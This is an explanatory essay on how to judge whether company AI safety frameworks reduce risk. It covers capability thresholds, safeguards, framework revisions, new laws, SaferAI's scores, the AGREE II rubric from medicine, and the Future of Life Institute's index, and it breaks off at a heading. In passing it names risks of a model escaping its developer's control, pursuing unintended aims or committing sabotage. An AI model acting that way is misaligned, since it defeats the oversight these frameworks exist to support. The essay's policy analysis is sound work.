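# How to judge whether an AI safety framework reduces risk

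## What a safety framework promises, and what it would mean for it to work

An AI safety framework is a company's written policy for finding, assessing and limiting the severe risks of its AI models, and for deciding when to hold a model back. These risks include an attacker building a biological weapon with a model's help, or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

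METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers have since begun to rely on these frameworks, so whether the frameworks reduce risk now matters to people outside the companies.

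### The usual parts

Most frameworks center on a conditional rule: if a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The rest of the document covers which dangers count, what the protections are, who decides, and how the rule can change.

The dangers METR found most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the other dangers. Beyond these, the lists differ. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, so a question about mass-casualty attacks barely applies to it.

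A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two thresholds, High for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for capability that could open new ones. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) points out that DeepMind's comparison is with a world without generative AI.

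These thresholds are described in words, so someone at the company has to decide which test results count as crossing them. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards and found that companies often don't explain what they mean by risk, why a threshold sits where it does, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Models do still cross thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

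A safeguard is a measure for preventing harm from a model. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. Others govern what customers can do with the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these safeguards against chemical and biological weapons: classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the protections) and rewards for outsiders who find a way past the protections. METR found safeguards on use in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven. Fewer set conditions for halting deployment (nine) or development (eight).

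The commitment to stop also varies in strength. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) rules out deploying a High-capability model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) similarly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer pauses alone, rivals with weaker protections may set the pace. Version 3.4, effective July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

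Google DeepMind may also consider other public models when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are already similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. A company can follow that rule exactly while the total risk rises.

A safety framework also sets out who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both bodies must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and a board committee oversees the process. In both cases, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether it may.

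All twelve companies also reserve the right to revise their frameworks, and they use it. Anthropic has issued nine editions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its board approves the changes, and the company publishes a log of them. Google DeepMind issued four editions in 23 months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

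*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes grading these documents from A to F, lists regular revision as a sign of robustness. But revisions can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a developer loosens a threshold whenever its models get close, the threshold doesn't constrain it, so an assessor has to establish which version applied when a given decision was made.

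### The laws that rely on frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. New York's RAISE Act will similarly require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). New York and California also require developers to report serious incidents.

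Companies may sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one higher than any the model has reached. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers since August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

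A framework can follow such rules closely without making anyone safer. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies to adapt, based mostly on the European code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that the sample might not comply fully with either, and said it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### From text to less harm

For a framework to prevent an attack, four things have to go right in order. The text has to call for suitable measures. The company has to follow the text, which is called adherence. The safeguards then have to hold against people trying to defeat them. Finally, stopping would-be attackers has to leave them worse off, rather than simply send them to another model.

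Success at one of these steps doesn't guarantee success at the next. A company can ignore an excellent framework. It can also follow its framework and still have weak safeguards. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but under its policy that review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review every year with filters that any determined amateur can get round. Safeguards can also hold without reducing harm. Google DeepMind concedes that some of its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

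A year without an attack doesn't prove that a safety framework worked, either. The safeguards may have held, nobody capable may have tried, or the model may have been too weak to help. Anthropic acknowledges the last possibility when it writes that an early argument that a model will not commit sabotage may depend heavily on the model's limited abilities.

By contrast, evidence that any one link in the chain is broken is enough to show that the framework isn't reducing risk. If a company ignores its framework, the framework deserves no credit for the company's filters, however good they are. A framework can even increase risk. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns that a framework with a weak evidence base can create a false sense of security, and a regulator who trusts it may fail to take a step that would have helped.

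### What "works" means

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity; Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take that definition from an international guide for writers of safety standards. A framework works if the risk with it is lower than the risk would have been without it:

effect of the framework = risk without it − risk with it

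To use invented numbers, suppose that a company's models would contribute to a catastrophic attack with a probability of 10 in 10,000 per year without the framework and 8 in 10,000 with it. The framework works, because it reduces the probability by 2 in 10,000. Whether the remaining 8 are tolerable is a separate judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* instead defines an effective framework as one that would keep risk to an acceptable level if the company adhered to it. The two standards can give different results. A framework may halve a large risk and still leave it intolerable, while a company with a weak model may have an acceptable level of risk for reasons unrelated to its framework.

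Whether a framework reduces risk depends on what the risk would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Comparisons with other alternatives measure something else. The thresholds for weapons compare a world with the model to a world with only older tools, which measures the danger of the model, not the value of the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company can lower the overall risk from AI relative to a world in which Anthropic did not exist. That could be true or false whether or not its framework reduces risk.

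The right comparison is with the same company building the same models without the framework. That company would still have some safeguards, because it would fear lawsuits, bad publicity and losing staff. A filter it would have installed anyway is therefore not an effect of the framework. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace. The pause is an effect of the framework only if Anthropic would not have paused without one.

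"Reduces risk" is still too broad to test, because a framework may do well against one danger and badly against another. A narrower claim gives the evidence something to bear on:

*A company's framework makes it less likely that its models help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack.*

The claim covers help that an attacker gets from the company's products or from stolen model weights, but not models that act on their own. It also sets no minimum death toll for a catastrophe, and the field has not agreed on one. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* puts the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary, while Anthropic uses the word in its ordinary sense without a number.

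### How far an observation should move belief

Much of the evidence on the claim comes as scores and grades. Reliability is whether different raters, or the same rater twice, give the same score. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose ten readers independently give a framework 70% for completeness. Their score is reliable, and it may well be a valid measure of completeness. If a newspaper then prints it as a measure of how well the company protects the public, the score is still reliable, but we don't know whether it is valid. The same problem applies to any score for a written text, including those from SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores frameworks. Scores can also be unreliable. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* cautions that many of its own criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may give inconsistent scores.

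An accurate observation may still be worth little if one would have expected it either way. The likelihood ratio captures this. It is the probability of the observation if the framework works, divided by its probability if the framework does not. To update a belief, one states it as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor starts at even odds that a framework works, then learns that the company has passed an outside review of its procedures. She thinks a company would pass with probability 0.8 if its framework works and 0.6 if it does not. Dividing 0.8 by 0.6 gives about 1.33, so the odds become 1.33 to 1 and her belief that the framework works rises from 50% to 57%. We can check this by counting cases. If 200 companies have frameworks and half of the frameworks work, 80 companies with working frameworks would pass,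 as would 60 whose frameworks do not work, and 80 out of 140 is 57%.

If the review is harder to pass, so that a company with a useless framework gets through with probability only 0.2, the ratio is 4 and a pass raises her belief to 80%. Companies with working frameworks pass as often as before, so the whole gain comes from the others passing less often. Failing the hard review is also stronger evidence, lowering her belief to 20%, compared with 33% for failing the easy one.

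Weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent of one another both when the framework works and when it doesn't. Three such observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise an estimate of 50% to about 70%. If all three are opinions of the same published text, the second and third mostly repeat the first, and the estimate should stay much closer to the 57% that one observation supports.

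The new laws change these ratios. When publication was voluntary, having a framework may have been a modest sign that a company took the risks seriously. SB 53 now requires every large developer it covers to publish one, so a company whose framework does nothing is about as likely to publish as a company whose framework works. The ratio is close to 1, so the document's existence is very little evidence that the framework works.

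## Scoring the written document

A framework's existence reveals so little that an assessor has to examine its contents. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Researchers have written several rubrics for AI safety frameworks. Medicine has an older rubric for clinical guidelines, the documents that set out how doctors should treat a condition, and there is far more evidence on how well it works.

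### Letter grades for AI frameworks

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose seven criteria in three groups: effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company is likely to follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can check both. They divide the criteria into 21 indicators, the specific things graders look for.

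| Group | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways to lower risk; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; the company's competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
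| Adherence | Empowerment | Staff's access to resources; their autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; audits of implementation |

Credibility is the criterion that bears most directly on whether a framework reduces risk. To judge it, a grader looks for a causal path from the company's measures to less harm. For biological weapons, a test might detect when a model can help a novice, a positive result would trigger a filter, and the filter would stop the help. The grader looks for evidence that each step works. Experiments and case studies count for more than agreement among experts, who may be biased.

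Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A to F. A framework earns an A if it fully satisfies the criterion, has only marginal room for improvement, and reflects effort that clearly matches the stakes. An F means it fails the criterion completely and almost every part needs work. The middle grades are harder to tell apart, as the paper proposing the rubric acknowledges.

They advise against a single overall grade because the criteria differ in importance. In their example, a framework gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If an A is worth five points and an F none, it averages 3.6, between a B and a C, although nobody has reason to think its measures work. As a possible alternative, they suggest multiplying the weighted scores for the three groups, so that a very low score for one drags down the overall score. But the weights in such a formula don't affect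 the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every framework's overall score. To make effectiveness count for more, one would have to raise its score to a power.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The cheapest is a survey of independent experts, preferably more than 20. A Delphi study surveys experts in several rounds, with feedback and discussion in between. In an audit, the graders see confidential material, interview staff and may watch safety tests, if the company cooperates. Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Those are four of the seven criteria, so a grader who has only the published text is partly guessing on more than half of the rubric. For instance, a framework can name the person responsible for safety without showing whether that person could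 stand up to the product team.

The rubric's authors illustrated it with five hypothetical frameworks and left the real ones to others.

### SaferAI's percentages

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2026) scored all twelve companies that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments. They used 65 narrow criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion requires a company to state the most risk it will accept in each area. The company can give a figure, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks, or just describe a scenario it would not tolerate.

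The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it turns that limit into measurable triggers. Ideally, the triggers come in pairs, so that when a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards' strength must reach a corresponding level. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

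A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance, then two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can identify exactly where it disagrees.

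| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
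| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best peer practice | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The last row combines the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 51%, nearly three times the median. This suggests that companies could write much better frameworks without inventing anything. The figure is probably a little too high, because the highest of twelve scores will sometimes be one where the raters were generous. It shows only that some company was willing to write down each commitment, and no company has tried to keep all of them at once.

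Governance has the most obvious room for improvement, since the best practices add up to 75% while the median company scores 20%. Only Anthropic documents anything like a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit. Other industries have long had both, so companies can adopt them without new science. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practices add up to only 28%. Every company scores below 25% for defining how much risk it will tolerate, and none scores above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk not already on its list.

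Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they modeled it on industries that had decades to develop their practices. A score of 34% therefore shows that the company's framework is far from that standard. It does not estimate how likely the company's safeguards are to fail.

Different weights or a few different judgement calls could also change the ranking. Meta beats Google DeepMind by one point, although DeepMind scores higher for risk treatment, the dimension that covers safeguards. If risk treatment counted twice, DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. Moving a company from 25% to 50% on one of the 65 criteria would change its total by about 0.4 points if that criterion had average weight, so three such judgement calls could reverse the order. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety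 Index* (2026) puts DeepMind slightly ahead on safety frameworks, though it graded newer documents.

The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. A company with that kind of help is likely to use the wording the raters look for, whether or not its models are safer.

The scores are also out of date for at least two companies. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is also newer than the document in the table. The 2024 edition of SaferAI's ratings is unsuitable for measuring progress because it covered everything a company had published, including research papers.

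### How medicine scores its guidelines

Doctors faced a similar problem when clinical guidelines multiplied and began to contradict one another. In 2003 an international group of guideline developers and researchers created a standard questionnaire for scoring a guideline's quality, called AGREE (Appraisal of Guidelines for Research and Evaluation). Its 2009 revision, AGREE II, is the most widely used tool of its kind, according to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017).

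Appraisers rate 23 statements about the guideline from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements, called items, belong to six domains: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. The score for a domain is

(points obtained − minimum possible) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) × 100%

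For example, if four appraisers rate the eight items in rigour of development, they give 32 ratings. The minimum total is 32 × 1 = 32 points and the maximum is 32 × 7 = 224. If their ratings add up to 96 points, the score is (96 − 32) / (224 − 32) = 64 / 192, or 33%.

The formula subtracts the minimum possible score because the scale starts at 1. Without the subtraction, the same guideline would get 96 / 224, or 43%, and one that scored 1 on every item would still get 14%. The formula can also hide disagreement. The total is 96 points if all four appraisers give every item a 3, or if two give every item a 5 and the other two give every item a 1.

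AGREE II has no total score. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2018), a survey of people who use guidelines, points out that, according to the AGREE II manual, the six domain scores "should not be aggregated into a single quality score". Appraisers instead finish by rating the guideline overall from 1 to 7 and separately judging whether they would recommend it, recommend it with modifications, or not recommend it.

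SaferAI averages its scores across dimensions, which a medical appraiser might object to because an average can hide a weakness in one dimension. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but xAI scores 5% for risk treatment and NVIDIA scores 14%. An investor who sees only the totals would not learn that xAI's framework has almost nothing on safeguards.

Appraisers often ignore the rule, perhaps because readers want a single number. In a 2017 review, Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues found that ten of the 70 publications that reported an overall quality rating had apparently just averaged the domains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) also averaged them in *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They appraised 36 documents on AI in medicine and reported a mean of 4.0 out of 7, the middle of the scale, with scores ranging from 2.2 to 5.5.

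Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, reported a separate score for each domain, which revealed a gap that an average would have hidden. The median score of the 16 documents they assessed was 86% for clarity of presentation but only 35% for rigour of development. The recommendations were easy to read, but it was hard to find out where they came from.

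### Whether raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as an intraclass correlation coefficient. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the documents rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means the raters agree about as much as they would if they scored at random.

The four appraisers in the study by Wang and colleagues had agreement coefficients above 0.7. The two radiology appraisers had coefficients between 0.72 and 0.78 for four of the domains, but only 0.36 for editorial independence and 0.31 for clarity. The clarity coefficient probably understates their agreement, because all 16 documents scored between 78% and 89% on clarity, and when documents barely differ, small disagreements make up most of the variation. This doesn't explain the low coefficient for editorial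 independence, where scores ranged from 33% to 92%.

Training appraisers helps less than one might expect, while worked examples seem to help a lot. In *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four appraisers scored rehabilitation guidelines, 227 by the end of the study. They had already trained on the AGREE II manual and held consensus meetings after a pilot. In the first round, their agreement still ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across the domains, with only clarity of presentation below zero. Another consensus meeting raised the range to 0.43–0.81.

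The team then wrote a workbook that grouped the seven points into three levels of performance and gave examples for every item. Agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. Some of this gain may have come from discussing and rescoring the same guidelines, but agreement stayed at 0.84 or above after an updated search added new guidelines. Mao and colleagues used a modified coefficient, so their figures are not directly comparable with the radiology figures.

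They also tried the workbook on two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini. Its examples raised agreement with human experts from 0.61 to 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.63 to 0.69 for o1-mini. Agreement between two human experts was 0.75. Both models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may do better. A regulator with dozens of frameworks to read, and new editions every few months, could reasonably use a model for a first pass and have people check the results.

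Nobody can calculate such a figure for SaferAI's study, because the reviewers worked from a score that one researcher had already given. The team reports that it continued until disagreements were "minimal", but colleagues who discuss a score until they agree may have persuaded one another. In the radiology study, the two appraisers discussed large gaps between their ratings to make sure that both had understood the item, then kept their original ratings, so the remaining disagreement stayed visible. SaferAI could do the same, though this would require a second full reading. The extra work would be worthwhile for risk analysis in particular, where ten of the twelve companies score below 22% and small disagreements could reorder most of the field.

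### Which parts of AGREE II fit a company's framework

The criteria for scope and purpose in medical guidelines apply almost unchanged to AI safety frameworks. Appraisers check that a medical guideline states its objectives, the health questions it covers and the patients it applies to. A framework should likewise state which harms and models it covers. An appraiser should check in particular whether it includes models that the company uses only internally, since California's SB 53 requires frameworks to address those too.

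Stakeholder involvement partly fits AI safety frameworks. Its items cover whether all the relevant professions helped to write the guideline, whether the developers sought patients' views, and whether the intended users are clear. A framework on biological weapons needs biologists and security specialists as well as machine-learning engineers, and an appraiser can check whether they contributed. Patients have no exact counterpart. The people at risk from an attack are the general public, most of whom have no dealings with the company, and it isn't obvious how the company should consult them.

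Rigour of development, the largest domain, is the most useful one to borrow. Its items cover how the developers searched for and selected evidence, how they weighed benefits against risks, and whether outside experts reviewed the guideline before publication. One item requires an explicit link between each recommendation and its evidence. Applied to a framework, it would require the company to show what evidence led it to set each capability threshold where it did. Most companies would do badly on this item because, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they have produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

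The same domain has an item on updating. A company may revise its framework to suit its next model, so an appraiser should look for a reason for each change as well as a procedure for making changes. Stelling and colleagues found cases where commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

AGREE II's "clarity of presentation" domain mostly fits safety frameworks. A framework's central rule is conditional, so it is useless unless people can tell when its condition is met. The exception is that AGREE II also gives credit for presenting different options for managing a medical condition. Doctors need those options because patients differ, but a list of permitted safeguards in a framework lets the company pick the cheapest.

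For applicability, appraisers look at barriers to using the guideline, practical tools, costs, and criteria for monitoring. All of this matters for a safety framework too, and the rubric by Alaga and colleagues covers much of it under feasibility and compliance. The barriers differ, however, because guideline authors mostly write for other people, who may lack time or equipment, while a company writes a framework for itself. The most likely obstacle is then the company's own release schedule. The AI rubric therefore needs a group of criteria on adherence, whereas AGREE II has nothing on whether authors will follow their own document.

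Editorial independence doesn't carry over to company frameworks. Its two items are that the funder's views have not influenced the content and that the authors have recorded and addressed their competing interests. A company pays for its framework, writes it, interprets it and profits from the models the framework restricts. Every company would therefore fail the first item, which would make it useless for distinguishing careful companies from careless ones. More useful questions are who can stop a release without depending on the people who want it, and whether anyone independent reviewed the text. The original two items are still worth applying to the people who grade frameworks. SaferAI's disclosure about G42 is the kind of statement the second item calls for.

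### A well-made document and a correct one

AGREE II measures how people made a guideline and how well they reported it, but has no item on whether the advice is right. Ochman and colleagues note that the low rigour scores in their results do not necessarily mean that the recommendations had little value, only that the developers reported too little about how they reached them. The two appraisers recommended all 16 documents for use, 12 of them with modifications, despite a median rigour score of 35%.

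Some findings look like evidence of validity and are not. In the 2017 review, a guideline's score for rigour was the best predictor of its overall rating. A rise of ten percentage points went with almost a threefold rise in the ratio of recommended to rejected guidelines. But the same appraisers gave both scores after reading the same text, so the result shows what appraisers value. They may not even know what they value. In the 2018 survey, users named editorial independence among the strongest influences on their overall judgement. In the review of actual appraisals, it had one of the weakest. (The survey was small, with usable answers from 51 of the 376 people contacted.)

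Mao and colleagues also found that 30 of the 106 rehabilitation guidelines with outside review met their definition of high quality, compared with only two of the 121 without it. Part of this association follows from the definition. A guideline needed at least 60% in the AGREE II rigour domain to count as high quality, and outside review is one of the items in that domain. Outside review may also produce better guidelines.

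A proper test of validity needs a standard from outside the document. Specialists could judge the recommendations without knowing the guideline's score, or researchers could compare patients whose doctors followed high-scoring guidelines with those whose doctors followed low-scoring ones. Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues note in their review that studies show guidelines can improve care. That finding doesn't establish whether higher-scoring guidelines improve care more.

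In medicine, there is still a decent reason to expect some connection between a rigorous process and good guidelines. A guideline developer who must search systematically and explain each choice will find it harder to select only the convenient studies. But this depends on there being good studies to find. Many medical treatments have been tested in trials that measured what happened to patients, and a developer who follows a rigorous process will report those results. There is much less evidence about how to prevent an AI-assisted attack, so a company could search diligently, report everything it found, and still have to guess where to set its threshold.

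Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own study, which assesses the "presence of commitments, not quality". A company can score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires auditors who lack expertise or independence. Suppose two companies publish identical frameworks, except that one requires stronger safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen and the other waits for a tenfold increase. The thresholds are equally clear and would earn the same score, but the second company would release models that the first would hold back.

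The study does not score presence alone, either. Cohere says it leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers the research on them immature. Yet it scored no more than 10% for giving a rationale, so the raters seem to have judged the quality of the explanation as well as its presence. The upper steps of the scale also refer to "implementation", which nobody can observe in a policy document.

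The link between higher scores and lower risk is an assumption. Stelling and colleagues suggest that moving from the median to best peer practice could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". They offer no data for this assumption, and it could be wrong because a company may do much more in private than it writes down, or promise a great deal and do little of it.

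### Why a vague text still counts against a company

Defenders of text scores can still point out that nobody can hold a company to a vague promise. Most of the twelve frameworks qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders then can't predict what the company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. Regulators have the same difficulty. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something.

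This is a good argument, and it implies that low scores are more informative than high ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measurable threshold appears in 90% of frameworks that reduce risk and 50% of those that don't. If an assessor starts at even odds and finds a threshold, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and her belief that the framework reduces risk rises to 64%. If she finds none, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and her belief falls to 17%.

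The effect would be smaller if many companies with vague documents had strict rules in private. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should publish such rules, because a framework is meant to let others scrutinise them. That is a fair demand, but an unpublished rule can still prevent an attack, so someone assessing risk can't conclude that a company has no strict rules just because it hasn't published any.

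Pressure for firm language can also backfire. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. A scale that rewards "we will" over "we may" gives the honest company a lower score. Fines for breaking one's own framework instead encourage weaker commitments, because a company that promises less has less to violate. An assessor who sees a framework's score change between editions should therefore compare the old and new text to see whether the company changed its plans or only the wording.

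## Asking experts to grade companies

You can learn little about a company from a new edition of its framework. One way to learn more is to have experts grade the company as a whole. The most prominent attempt is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition came out in July 2026.

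### From evidence to a grade

Institute staff chose nine companies, mostly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. They then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
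| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; user privacy; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling highly capable AI; research on control |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Incident reporting; positions on AI laws |

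The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from companies' own documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company 35 questions about things companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower policies and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven reviewers then read the files. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer gave the companies letter grades only in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against fixed standards, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A.

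The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to rewards for finding flaws. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged those six scores for an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
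|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
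| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Three companies score above 2 and the other six below 1.4. For readers interested in biological attacks, the reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run one on the model the index covered, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of their safety tests. Reviewers credited Meta with strong threat modeling but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

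The grades in the safety frameworks column also depend on more than frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not published a safety framework, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai still got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### The arithmetic behind the letters

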